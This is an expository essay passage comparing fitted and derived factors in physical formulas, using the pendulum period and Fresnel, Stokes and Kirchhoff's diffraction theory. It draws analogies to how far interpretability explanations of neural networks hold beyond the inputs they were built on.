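# Fitted correction factors and first-principles derivations: when an explanation of a model's behaviour holds beyond the data it was matched to

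## What fitted factors, derivations and regimes are

A fitted factor is a quantity in a formula chosen to make the formula match observations, with no independent reason for its value. A derivation obtains a formula from more general equations and stated assumptions. A formula's regime is the range of conditions over which it was developed or tested. Both methods can produce a formula that agrees with every available measurement, and the difference between them often shows only outside that regime.

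The problem is an old one in physics. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's 1818 theory of diffraction, the spreading of light past edges, contained two factors that Gustav Kirchhoff later derived from the wave equation. A newer version of the problem concerns neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI. Researchers who do post-hoc interpretation try to explain how a trained network works by studying its behaviour or its internals. Their evidence comes from a particular set of inputs, but people often want to rely on the explanation for other inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the need for safety guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs as one of the main reasons to look inside a network.

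### A pendulum at small and large swings

A student pulls a small heavy bob on a light rod of length L aside by an angle θ₀, lets go, and times the swings with a stopwatch. For angles up to 10°, the period T (the time for one full swing there and back) hardly depends on θ₀. The student writes T = c√L and adjusts c until the formula fits the measurements. With L in metres and T in seconds, c is about 2.01. This c is a fitted factor because the student chose it to match the measurements and can't explain why it has that value.

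A derivation reaches the same number from the equation of motion, which Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, write as

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles in radians, sin θ is very nearly θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with a simple solution, whose period is T₀ = 2π√(L/g). On Earth 2π/√g is 2.006, so the student's c now has an explanation. It also has a wider use. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the value 2.01 fails for swings of every size, while 2π/√g gives the right figure, near 4.9.

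The derivation of T₀ still replaces sin θ with θ, which makes T₀ shorter than the true period by an amount that grows with the amplitude. The true period is about 0.2% longer than T₀ at 10° and 18% longer at 90°. Lima and Arun estimate that a stopwatch experiment typically has an error of 0.1%. T₀ stays within that margin only up to 7°.

Keeping sin θ and using the conservation of energy gives the exact period as an integral:

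T = 4√(L/g) ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin² φ), for φ from 0 to π/2, with k = sin(θ₀/2).

No elementary formula equals this integral, but a short one comes close when k is small. For small x, 1/√(1 − x) is roughly 1 + x/2, and sin² φ averages one half over the range, so T is roughly T₀(1 + k²/4). For small swings k is roughly θ₀/2, which gives

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16).

Lima and Arun credit this correction to Bernoulli, in 1749. The 16 follows from the algebra and requires no pendulum measurements.

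| Swing | True period ÷ T₀ | Constant period too short by | Corrected period too short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 60° | 1.073 | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| 90° | 1.180 | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| 150° | 1.762 | 43% | 19% |

The correction extends the regime a good deal, but it also fails eventually. As the swing approaches 180°, with the bob balanced almost upright, the true period grows without limit, while the corrected formula never exceeds 1.62 T₀. Unlike the student's c, the derivation provides a way to estimate where the formula will stop working, because anyone can evaluate the first omitted term, 11θ₀⁴/3072, before building a pendulum. At 90° this term is 0.022, which accounts for most of the gap in the table.

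Even the exact integral holds only in a limited regime, since it assumes a rigid rod and no friction. Beyond about 35°, earlier stopwatch measurements gave longer periods than the integral gives, which Lima and Arun attributed to air damping. They got closer to the exact values by hanging a 0.4 kg lead cylinder from 1.5 metres of cotton thread and timing it electronically with a laser beam.

### Why a formula may match the data

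Sometimes a formula matches because someone tuned a factor until it did, but a factor fitted this way can still be well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the philosopher Deborah Mayo's example of computing a class's average exam score from the students' marks. The average is fitted to the data, and it is as well supported as a number can be. It is harder to establish what else a fit supports. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher John Worrall's example of the wave theory of light. The theory does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but an experimenter can compute it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the theory with that wavelength only if there are separate grounds for thinking that light is a wave. Once the wavelength is set, a different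 experiment with a single slit tests the theory, because nothing remains to adjust. In the same way, timings at one length give the student c, and timings at a second length test the formula.

A fitted factor can also match the data because it makes little difference in that regime. Suppose the student guesses that the period grows with the square of the swing and writes T = T₀(1 + bθ₀²), with b unknown and T₀ already known. If all the swings are 7° or less and the timings are good to 0.1%, every value of b from 0 to 1/8 fits. At 90°, those values give periods from 1.00 to 1.31 times T₀, so a value chosen at random from that range would pass every test at small swings but could be badly wrong for large ones.

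At 7°, θ₀² is only 0.015, so a change in b moves the period by about a sixty-seventh as much. A 0.1% error in one timing therefore makes b uncertain by 0.067, which is more than its true value of 1/16, or 0.0625. A single timing at 40° with the same percentage error reduces the uncertainty to 0.002. The student would need more than a thousand timings at 7°, and a stopwatch with no consistent bias, to do as well. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) call sensitivity and identifiability "two sides of the same coin", because data on an output that barely responds to a parameter cannot determine that parameter precisely. They also warn that a parameter that was unimportant in the original data can become critical when predicting under new conditions.

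This insensitivity is often welcome. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) uses the example of liquids, whose behaviour over lengths and times much larger than those of molecules depends only on viscosity and density. Someone with an entirely mistaken picture of water molecules could still predict the flow in a pipe from those two numbers, so a correct prediction would not be evidence for the picture. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) make this argument about cell biology in *Simulating is not always understanding*. They compare two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos, one with thirteen free parameters and another with three, in which a measured response curve replaces part of the molecular detail. Both produce much the same oscillations. A modeller who had only the larger model and a good fit would therefore have learned little about most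 of the thirteen values, or about whether the mechanisms they describe operate in the cell.

Finally, a formula may match the data because its factors follow from something more general, as 1/16 follows from the equation of motion. Agreement is then evidence for the equation and for the approximations made in deriving the factors. But a derived factor may make no difference to the match. Timings at 5° agree with Bernoulli's correction but would agree nearly as well without it, so they are no evidence for the 1/16, even if the algebra is sound.

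### Neural networks and their exact equations

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training automatically changes the weights, little by little, to reduce the network's errors on a large collection of examples, called the training data. The trained network processes an input in stages, called layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations.

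Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into short pieces and keeps a list of activations, h, for each position in the text. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the activations at each position separately. The attention part, Attn, consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For every pair of positions, a head computes how much the later one should draw on the earlier one, then adds the corresponding mixture to the list. Because every component adds its output to the same running total, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

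An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data on which a network was trained or an explanation was built, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The network and the explanation can have different regimes. For example, a language model may handle poetry well even though the researchers who explained one of its components looked only at news reports. If the component's behaviour on poetry then doesn't match the explanation, that is a failure of the explanation rather than the model.

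Ablation means removing part of a network, or overwriting its activations with reference values, to see how the output changes. If nothing changes, the part may still matter on other inputs, or another part may do the same job. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it.

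Faithfulness is how closely an explanation agrees with what the network computes on a stated set of inputs. Many explanations describe a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out a particular task. One common check is to overwrite everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the original performance remains. Circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues. Such a score describes the circuit's faithfulness only on the inputs used to measure it.

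*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which the chosen inputs cannot distinguish two explanations. A network translates from English to Spanish, which marks gender, and one of its neurons (a single activation) controls whether the output is masculine. In the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher who looks only at similar sentences can label the neuron "doctor" or "male", and both labels fit perfectly. Only the "doctor" label would mean that the network infers gender from profession, which is a bias. A sentence about a female doctor could show which label is right, but more sentences of the same kind could not, just as no number of perfectly timed pendulums would reveal b if every swing were vanishingly small.

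A large difference from physics is that anyone who has a network's weights and architecture (the order of its operations) already has its exact equations, whereas Fresnel did not have the wave equation in a form that would have given him his factors. The network's equations hold for every input, familiar or not. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, call this "a complete description of the network and its computations", but observe that nobody who has it can say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

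We lack a short account of how trained networks work. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably compact set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect networks that deal with a complicated world may resist such compression too. A more hopeful view is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls "explanatory optimism". Nobody has proved either view, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

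A short account has to leave something out, as the constant period leaves out the difference between θ and sin θ. It also may not be the only account that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Full-sized networks have too many candidates to list, so researchers usually choose an account because it matches on the inputs they happened to study. Unlike the student with the stopwatch, they can test that account by running the network on almost any new input.

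To assess any explanation of this kind, whether in optics or in a network, we need to know what was matched to data, what was derived, what happened outside the original regime, and why.

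## Fresnel's 1818 theory of diffraction and its two factors

In 1690 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens published a rule for finding where a light wave goes next. Every point on the wavefront, the surface the wave has reached at some instant, sends out a small spherical wave, called a secondary wave. The surface that just touches all these spheres is the wavefront a moment later. The rule correctly gives the laws of reflection and refraction. Shadows are harder to explain, because secondary waves at the edge of a beam also spread sideways, where people normally see no light. Huygens answered, in a passage that MathPages quotes, that outside the beam these waves "do not combine at the same instant to produce one single wave". He thought of light as separate pulses with no regular rhythm, so he could not ask what happens when the crest of one wave meets the trough of another. He treated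 the sideways waves as having no effect, which would mean that light never bends round an edge.

Light bends slightly as it passes the edge of an object. When the object is lit by a small bright source, several narrow bands, alternately bright and dark, appear just outside its shadow. These bands are called fringes, and the shadow of a wire has them inside it too. Fresnel, a civil engineer, began measuring fringes in 1815, using a micrometer he had built himself and sunlight focused through a drop of honey.

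Fresnel's first explanation combined only two rays at a time. For the fringes outside a shadow, one ray came straight from the source and the other bounced off the edge of the object. They would produce a bright band where they arrived crest on crest and a dark band where they arrived crest on trough. This put the bands in the wrong places unless the reflected ray lost half a wavelength at the edge, so Fresnel assumed that it did. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, called this the "difficulty of the half-undulation". The lost half-wavelength was a fitted factor, which Fresnel adopted because it made the predicted fringes roughly match the observed ones.

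Narrow slits showed that the two-ray account was wrong. If the light came only from the slit's edges, a point beyond the slit exactly one wavelength farther from one edge than from the other would be bright, because the two waves would arrive in step, but it is dark. Fresnel recalls in *Oeuvres complètes d'Augustin Fresnel* that this first showed him the error and led him to a new theory.

### Adding up the whole wavefront

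In the new theory, light reaches the point from every part of the slit. The ray from the middle is half a wavelength longer than the ray from the near edge and half a wavelength shorter than the ray from the far edge. The wave from each part of one half of the slit therefore arrives exactly out of step with the wave from a matching part of the other half, and the light from the two halves cancels.

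Fresnel generalized this in the memoir he submitted to the French Academy of Sciences in July 1818. The vibration at any point is the sum of the vibrations that each part of the wavefront, in any one of its earlier positions, would send there on its own. If an obstacle blocks part of the wavefront, that part drops out of the sum. Huygens had allowed light only where the secondary waves agree exactly, but in Fresnel's theory there is some light everywhere except where they cancel exactly.

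To add the waves, he treated each one much like a force, with a size and a direction. We can picture each wave as an arrow whose length is the wave's amplitude (the size of its vibration) and whose direction is its phase (how far it is through its cycle). Joining all the arrows end to end gives the total, and the square of the total's length is the intensity, which is what the eye responds to.

In modern notation, for a source at distance a behind the wavefront, the sum is

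U = C ∬ K(χ) · (A e^(ika)/a) · (e^(iks)/s) dS,

over the unobstructed part of the wavefront. Here U is the total arrow at the observation point P, and A sets the strength of the source. The distance from a patch of wavefront dS to P is s, and k = 2π/λ, where λ is the wavelength. The expression e^(iks) is an arrow of length one that makes a full turn for every wavelength travelled, and dividing by s makes the secondary wave weaken as it spreads.

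The formula contains two factors missing from Huygens's picture. The obliquity factor K(χ) describes how a secondary wave weakens as the angle χ between its direction and straight ahead increases. The phase factor C is a constant, which textbooks give as −i/λ. Multiplying an arrow by −i turns it a quarter of a circle, so C shifts every secondary wave by a quarter of a cycle. It also scales the waves by 1/λ.

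### Half-period zones

We can find the size of C by considering an unobstructed wave. Suppose P is a distance b in front of the wavefront. Spheres around P with radii b, b + λ/2, b + λ and so on divide the wavefront into a central cap and a series of rings. These regions are called half-period zones because the secondary waves from each one arrive at P spread over half a cycle.

A thin ring of wavefront between distances s and s + ds from P has an area of 2πa s ds/(a + b). The s in the area cancels the s that weakens the secondary wave, so every zone contributes about equally, apart from K. Within a zone the arrows fan out through half a turn, and their sum points a quarter-turn from the first of them. The next zone's arrows fan through the other half-turn and point the opposite way. Doing the integral, zone j contributes

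C · 2iλ · K_j · U₀, with a plus sign for odd j and a minus sign for even j,

where U₀ is the wave that should arrive at P when nothing is in the way. The total is then C · 2iλU₀ times

K₁ − K₂ + K₃ − K₄ + …

Splitting each odd term into halves turns this series into

K₁/2 + (K₁/2 − K₂ + K₃/2) + (K₃/2 − K₄ + K₅/2) + …

If K changes smoothly, each bracket is almost zero, because K₂ is nearly the average of K₁ and K₃. If K also falls to zero by the last zone, that zone adds nothing, and the whole wavefront contributes half as much as its first zone would alone.

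The sum is therefore C · iλ · K₁ · U₀, which must equal U₀ because unobstructed light simply carries on. Setting K to 1 in the forward direction gives C = 1/(iλ) = −i/λ. The factor −i cancels the quarter-cycle shift that came from adding up the fan of arrows, and 1/λ cancels the λ. Deriving this constant requires neither fringe measurements nor the wave equation, but without the wave equation, the only explanation for the quarter-cycle shift in C is that the sum comes out wrong if it is missing.

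The series also shows that the shape of K matters little. The table compares two arbitrary guesses for K, for red light of 638 nanometres (nm) and with the source and P each a metre from the wavefront.

| Zone | Outer radius | Angle χ | K if cos χ | K if cos² χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.56 mm | 0.06° | 0.9999994 | 0.9999987 |
| 100th | 5.6 mm | 0.65° | 0.99994 | 0.99987 |
| 10,000th | 56 mm | 6.5° | 0.994 | 0.987 |

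The two guesses differ noticeably only thousands of zones into the series, where neighbouring terms cancel. But K can't be 1 in every direction, because the zone on the far side of the source would then produce a second wave at P as strong as the real one. K therefore has to weaken the wave in some directions, though any smooth weakening will do.

### Fresnel's measurements

To calculate distances in millimetres from the theory, Fresnel needed the wavelength λ of his light. He measured it using a slit with a cylindrical lens behind it, which made the calculation simple. The dark bands are evenly spaced, apart from a double gap in the middle, and the spacing is bλ/c for a slit of width c at a distance b from the micrometer. In one of his examples, the slit was 2 mm wide and 1.14 m from the micrometer, and three successive double spacings measured 0.72, 0.73 and 0.72 mm. Those figures give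 a wavelength of about 634 nm. He settled on 638 nm for the red light that came through his coloured glass, based on five observations of this kind.

The wavelength was thus a fitted quantity, but he fitted it in one arrangement and used it in others, just as in Worrall's example of sodium light. The other arrangements were a single straight edge, a slit without a lens, and a narrow strip. For the straight edge he needed to consider only a slice through the wavefront at right angles to the edge. The intensity is then proportional to

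[∫ cos(πz²(a + b)/(abλ)) dz]² + [∫ sin(πz²(a + b)/(abλ)) dz]²,

where z is the distance along the slice. No simple formula gives these integrals between arbitrary limits, so he computed a table of them by hand. Just outside the shadow, his figures make the first bright band 1.37 times as intense as the open light and the first dark band 0.78 times. The contrast then fades, and the seventh dark band still has 0.92 of the open light. This explained why the fringes beside a shadow are so few and so faint.

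The positions of the bands also distinguish the new theory from the old one with its lost half-wavelength. Both make the distance from the shadow's edge to the first dark band equal to

n √(λb(a + b)/(2a)),

but n is 2 in the old theory and 1.873 in the new. With a and b both one metre, that means 1.60 mm against 1.50 mm. The gap is only about 3% for the second dark band and keeps shrinking. The old theory had been nearly right here because the edge does behave roughly like a source of delayed light. To put the dark bands almost exactly where the new theory puts them, the lost half-wavelength would have to be five-eighths.

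Fresnel pointed out that very precise observations could decide between the two values, and his were precise enough to do so. Across many combinations of distances, the calculated and measured positions of the dark bands agreed to better than 1.5% in almost every case. The slit and the strip were harder tests than the edge, because he had to recalculate the pattern for every new set of distances and had nothing left to adjust.

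Fresnel also tested a consequence that needs no integrals. Two slits of different widths should produce identical patterns at certain distances, because the path differences across the slits match. A 2 mm slit 3.01 m from the light and 1.24 m from the micrometer should give the same fringes as a 1.5 mm slit at 1.05 m and 0.93 m, and the measured fringes matched. He repeated the test with steel wires 1.325 and 0.78 mm thick. Their patterns matched less well, but he thought the differences were no larger than the errors to expect with such broad fringes.

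All these measurements were of position. His tables record brightness only in notes such as "bright" and "very pale", so they are a much weaker check on the calculated intensities.

### Poisson's bright spot

In March 1817 the Academy had announced diffraction as the subject of its prize. Three of the five judges, Pierre-Simon Laplace, Jean-Baptiste Biot and Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. Photoniques (2019), a French optics magazine, describes the other two, François Arago and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, as supporters of the wave theory, although some historians consider Gay-Lussac uncommitted. The only entry besides Fresnel's was poor.

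Poisson noticed that Fresnel's sum is easy to calculate for a point directly behind the centre of a round disc. The disc covers the first few zones, and the contributions from the rest still form an alternating series that adds up to half of its first term, just as the full series does. That term is almost as large as K₁, so the centre of the shadow should be about as bright as if the disc were not there. Poisson apparently meant this to show that the theory was absurd.

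Arago tried the experiment with a metal disc 2 mm across, fixed to a glass plate with wax and lit from a small source, and found the bright spot. The Academy awarded Fresnel the prize in March 1819. Arago later learned that two astronomers, Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Maraldi, had seen such a spot a century earlier. The spot was still a fair test of the theory, since neither Fresnel nor Poisson had used their observations. The printed memoir mentions the centre of a disc's shadow as a case where the calculation is simple, but Fresnel's editors record that he added that passage for the printing, so it isn't evidence that he had foreseen the spot.

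Fresnel had measured only straight edges, so he could work with a single slice through the wavefront, but a disc requires a sum over the whole surface. If light came only from the two nearest points of an edge, there would be no particular reason to expect full brightness at the centre of the disc's shadow. Arago's result was therefore good evidence that the entire unobstructed wavefront contributes and that its parts interfere.

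Nobody could have learned anything about the obliquity factor, K, from the disc experiment, however. With the source and the observer each a metre from the disc, light passing the rim turns through only 0.11° on its way to the centre. The spot would fall short of full brightness by about four parts in a million if K were cos χ, and by about eight if K were cos² χ. Fresnel had not tried this arrangement, but its angles were well within the range he had tried.

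### Whether Fresnel fitted the factors

Textbooks often say that Fresnel had to multiply his secondary waves by −i/λ, and by an obliquity factor that falls to zero at 90°, to match experiment. In this account, both factors were fitted to the data and remained arbitrary until Kirchhoff derived them.

In his own derivation, Fresnel in effect set K to 1 and argued that the error would not be noticeable. He expected a secondary wave to be strongest straight ahead, because the original impulse runs in that direction, and he assumed that nothing travels backwards. He thought the exact law would be very difficult to find, "but, fortunately, we have no need of knowing it" (Henry Crew's 1900 English translation, reproduced in Superphysics' *The Wave Theory of Light*). He reasoned that where rays arrive at a marked slant, two adjacent arcs of wavefront whose paths differ by half a wavelength are almost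 equal in length, so their waves cancel. The remaining rays are all nearly straight ahead, so he gave them equal strength.

In a footnote, Fresnel argued that the forward velocities of the particles in the medium should vary as the cosine of the angle, and that a cosine hardly changes when the angle is near zero. He used the cosine to justify leaving the law out, and he didn't compare it with any fringe. The astronomer John Herschel took a similar view of the theory's foundations in *On Light*. He described the sideways spreading of an interrupted wave, and its weakening with angle, as a "theoretical postulate" that rested on the analogy of sound.

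Fresnel's theory has no phase factor. In his integrals, the secondary waves differ in phase from the original wave only because of the distance they have travelled. The extra quarter-cycle shift appeared later, in Kirchhoff's formula. Fresnel also left the overall scale undetermined. He says in another footnote that he does not know how strong a wave a given patch of wavefront sends out, and he needed only relative strengths. For a wavefront at distance 1 from the source and a point at distance x, the secondary waves weaken as 1/(x − 1), while the patches that produce a given path difference grow in area as (x − 1)/x. The product is proportional to 1/x, as is the amplitude of an ordinary spherical wave, whatever constant is put in front.

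He could leave out the quarter-cycle because it has no effect on intensity. If X is the cosine integral and Y is the sine integral, the intensity is X² + Y². Delaying every secondary wave by the same phase φ replaces X with X cos φ − Y sin φ, and Y with X sin φ + Y cos φ. The squares of these still add up to X² + Y², so the delay turns the total arrow without changing its length. The scale 1/λ also cancels, because a fringe is bright or dark only relative to the unobstructed light, and the same constant multiplies both.

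The missing shift does make the theory inconsistent. Fresnel's principle allows the calculation to start from any earlier position of the wavefront, so the light can be carried to P in one step or in two, with a stop at an intermediate wavefront. Without the factor −i/λ, one step shifts the calculated phase at P by a quarter-cycle and two steps shift it by half a cycle, but the phase shouldn't depend on the number of steps. Fresnel concluded that the intensity must be the same for every starting position, which is true with or without the shift. Red light vibrates about 470 trillion times a second, and he had no means of recording its phase directly.

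The textbooks are right that Fresnel had no derivation of either factor, and that a complete formula needs both. Without the quarter-turn and the scale, the sum does not reproduce a free wave, and without some weakening it produces an extra wave. The 1818 theory gives no reason for the factors in the modern integral except that they make it work. But Fresnel did not adjust numbers until his fringes came out right, which would have been the opposite of his stated aims. In an early version of the memoir, he promises an explanation that relies on Huygens's principle alone, with no secondary hypotheses. According to his biography on MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, he thought a true theory was "free of all auxiliary hypotheses". He had already got rid of one such hypothesis, the lost half-wavelength.

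Fresnel could not have fitted the factors from those measurements even if he had wanted to. The phase does not affect intensity, and the scale cancels when bright is compared with dark. K does affect the intensity in principle, but at the seventh dark band beside a straight edge, with distances of a metre, light from the edge arrives at about 0.24° to the straight-ahead direction. A cosine law would weaken that light by less than one part in 100,000, and his measurements were good to about one part in 100. They did determine the wavelength, and they were precise enough to distinguish 1.873 from 2. They required only that K stay close to 1 near the forward direction, which almost any smooth law does.

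Larger angles occur very close to an obstacle. Fresnel used a lens with a focal length of about 2 mm to examine the fringes of a silk thread as near to the thread as he could, and the ratios of their spacings seemed to him to have changed a little. He expected the law to fail at such short distances, because the rays met at a considerable slant and he could no longer treat them as equal. For the first dark band, a cosine law would weaken the light from the edge by 1% at roughly 0.06 mm from the thread. He also suspected that light reflecting off the silk was disturbing the pattern, and he had no measurement that could separate the two effects. The remark is in a footnote within six pages that Crew's translation omits.

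## Kirchhoff's derivation from the wave equation

Fresnel assumed that secondary waves were equally strong in all directions close to straight ahead, and he gave no law for their strength in other directions. George Gabriel Stokes, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, derived such a law more than thirty years before Kirchhoff did. He presented *On the Dynamical Theory of Diffraction* to the Cambridge Philosophical Society in November 1849, and it appeared in a volume of the Society's *Transactions* dated 1856.

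Like most physicists of the time, Stokes took light to be a vibration of the ether, a medium that supposedly filled all space. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, so each layer of the ether would have to resist sliding over the next. He therefore gave the ether the equations of motion of an elastic solid. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but transverse waves in an elastic solid obey the same wave equation as light in a vacuum, so much of his calculation still holds.

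Stokes didn't think that dividing a wave into secondary waves required any hypothesis about light. Small motions add, so we can divide a wave on paper just as we divide a rod into short lengths to calculate its centre of gravity. He did have to assume that the screen stops the light that hits it and leaves the rest unchanged. As evidence, he noted that the pattern is the same whether the screen is paper or foil, and whether a hair or a wire of equal thickness divides the opening, but these observations were of light travelling nearly straight ahead.

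### Stokes's law for secondary waves

Stokes imagined a flat wave crossing a fixed plane. In every short interval, a thin film of disturbed ether passes through the plane, with both a displacement and a velocity. He worked out how a disturbance spreads from a small region of an elastic solid, and applied the result to a patch of the film with area dS. At a distance r of many wavelengths, and at an angle θ from straight ahead, the film's velocity contributes

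f′(vt − r) dS / (4πr),

and its displacement contributes the same quantity multiplied by cos θ. Here f is the wave's profile, f′ is the slope of that profile, v is the speed of light and t is the time. A further factor depends on the direction of vibration, but it equals 1 for rays at right angles to the vibration. The two contributions add up to

(1 + cos θ) f′(vt − r) dS / (4πr).

If the profile is a sine wave, f(x) = sin(2πx/λ), its slope is (2π/λ) cos(2πx/λ), and the secondary wave becomes

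(1/λ) · ½(1 + cos θ) · cos(2π(vt − r)/λ) · dS/r.

This contains everything that Fresnel's sum lacked. The change from sine to cosine is the quarter-cycle shift, the slope supplies the 1/λ, and ½(1 + cos θ) is an obliquity factor. The contributions from velocity and displacement are equal and add straight ahead, but they cancel directly backwards, where cos θ is −1. As a check, Stokes added up the secondary waves from an infinite plane and recovered the original wave in front of the plane, with no wave behind it.

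Archibald Smith had already found both the quarter-cycle shift and the 1/λ factor by requiring the secondary waves of an unobstructed flat wave to add up to that wave, as the zone argument does. Philip Kelland had found the 1/λ by equating the total light on a screen with the light entering the opening. He worked with intensities, so his method could not give the shift. Stokes pointed out that these arguments, and his own check, involve only the part of each secondary wave that travels nearly straight ahead, so in all other directions his formula depended on the mechanics alone.

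The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had concluded that an opening reflects some of the light falling on it, and suggested looking for these rays with very black screens. Stokes's formula implied that the rays would be far too weak to notice in any ordinary case of diffraction. Stokes thought that only a grating of extremely fine threads could make them visible, and that even then it might be impossible to separate them from light reflected by the threads.

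### A test with polarized light

Stokes tested a different consequence of his theory. In polarized light, the vibration keeps to one direction at right angles to the ray. Physicists could identify the light's plane of polarization, but they disagreed about whether the vibration was perpendicular to this plane, as Fresnel believed, or lay in it.

Suppose a ray vibrates at 45° to the vertical and diffraction turns it sideways by 60°. The new vibration must be at right angles to the new ray. In Stokes's theory it stays as close as it can to the old direction, so the vertical part is unaffected and the horizontal part shrinks by cos 60°, or one half. The vibration is now only 27° from the vertical. In general,

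tan(new angle) = cos θ × tan(old angle).

If Fresnel was right that the vibration is perpendicular to the plane of polarization, the plane turns towards the horizontal, to 63° from the vertical. If the vibration lies in the plane of polarization, the plane turns towards the vertical, to 27° from it. An observer with a polarizing prism can easily tell these two angles apart.

Ordinary diffracted light is too faint to see at such angles, so Stokes borrowed a glass plate ruled with a diamond at about 1,300 lines to the inch. He lit this grating with sunlight and measured light diffracted by about 20° to 60°, whereas Fresnel's fringes had involved angles of a fraction of a degree.

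Stokes had derived the law for empty space, but in his experiments the light diffracted at the boundary between glass and air, where refraction also turns the plane of polarization. He couldn't calculate the combined effect exactly, so he calculated two limits, one with all the diffraction taking place just before the grooves and the other with it just after them. In an experiment at 55°38′ with the grooves on the far side of the plate, for light that starts at 45° from the vertical, the limits are 48° and 61° on Fresnel's view and 29° and 38° on the opposite view. His measurements correspond to 47°, which is just outside the range for Fresnel's view and far from the other.

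The measurements agreed best with theory when Stokes assumed that the light diffracted before it reached the grooves. He offered a reason for this afterwards, but admitted that he could not have predicted it with confidence, and he later called the assumption largely empirical. The assumption was fitted to the measurements, though the theory it belonged to was derived. His conclusion didn't depend on it, because the ranges for the two views do not overlap.

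This test did not check the obliquity factor, 1 + cos θ, because the factor multiplies the vertical and horizontal parts of the vibration equally and so does not affect its direction. Measuring brightness with the grating would hardly have helped. Joseph von Fraunhofer, a German maker of optical instruments, had found that one of his glass gratings produced spectra more than twice as bright on one side as on the other. Stokes attributed the difference to the shape of the grooves. At 60°, such an effect could easily hide a factor of ½(1 + cos θ).

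Other experimenters disagreed even about the direction of vibration. Whewell called Stokes's method exceedingly ingenious in theory, but difficult to carry out decisively. The physicist Holtzmann accepted the reasoning and repeated the test. His glass gratings gave inconsistent results. A grating made in lampblack gave consistent ones that pointed to the opposite conclusion from Stokes's, although the size of the rotation did not agree very well with theory. In 1858 Whewell still considered the matter doubtful. The next year, in *On the bearing of the Phenomena of Diffraction*, Stokes replied to F. Eisenlohr, who had written on the question without access to Stokes's original paper.

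In 1860 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz tried several kinds of grating, especially ones made in smoke, and sided with Stokes. He also described a source of error that he had overlooked for some time and that he thought had probably misled Holtzmann.

The electromagnetic theory of light eventually changed the question by describing light as an electric and a magnetic vibration at right angles to each other. By 1892, according to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, physicists agreed that the electric force is perpendicular to the plane of polarization and the magnetic force lies in it. Each of the rival directions therefore belongs to a real vibration. Poincaré thought the question still had no certain answer for anyone who kept the elastic theory, despite hopes that diffraction would settle it.

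### The integral theorem

Kirchhoff published his derivation in Berlin in 1882. He started from the wave equation,

∂²ψ/∂t² = c²∇²ψ,

where ψ is the size of the vibration, c is the speed of light, and ∇²ψ is the sum of the second derivatives of ψ in the three directions of space. ∇²ψ is positive wherever ψ is lower than the average of its immediate surroundings. The vibration at each point therefore accelerates towards that average, and disturbances spread at speed c.

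For light of a single frequency we can write ψ as U e^(−iωt), where U is the arrow that describes the amplitude and phase at each place, and ω is 2π times the frequency. Differentiating twice with respect to time multiplies ψ by −ω², so the wave equation becomes

∇²U + k²U = 0, with k = ω/c = 2π/λ.

The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had used this equation for sound in 1859. Kirchhoff's own argument allowed the light to vary with time in any way, but the single-frequency version is shorter and leads to the same diffraction formula.

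The next step uses a theorem that George Green, an English mathematician, published in 1828. It relates what two smooth functions, U and G, do throughout a region to what they do on its surface:

∭ (G∇²U − U∇²G) dV = ∬ (U ∂G/∂n − G ∂U/∂n) dS.

The left-hand integral covers the region and the right-hand one covers its surface. ∂/∂n is the derivative in the direction perpendicular to the surface, pointing into the region. If both functions obey the single-frequency equation, ∇²U = −k²U and ∇²G = −k²G, so the left-hand side is zero.

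To find the light at a point P inside the region, we take U to be the light and G to be e^(iks)/s, a spherical wave centred on P, where s is the distance from P. This G obeys the equation everywhere except at P itself, where it is infinite, so we cut out a tiny sphere of radius ε around P. The sphere adds a second piece to the surface. On it, the slope of G is very nearly −1/ε², and the area is 4πε², so the term U ∂G/∂n contributes −4πU(P). The term G ∂U/∂n contributes only about 4πε times the slope of U, which vanishes as the sphere shrinks. Since the two pieces of surface must together give zero,

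U(P) = (1/4π) ∬ [U ∂/∂n(e^(iks)/s) − (e^(iks)/s) ∂U/∂n] dS.

This is the integral theorem, which gives the light at P from its value and slope on any closed surface around P that has no sources inside. It is exact and involves no assumptions about screens. If P lies outside the surface, there is no sphere to cut out and the integral is zero. The secondary waves from the surface therefore cancel completely on the side the light came from, as Stokes had found for a flat wave.

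### The opening and the screen

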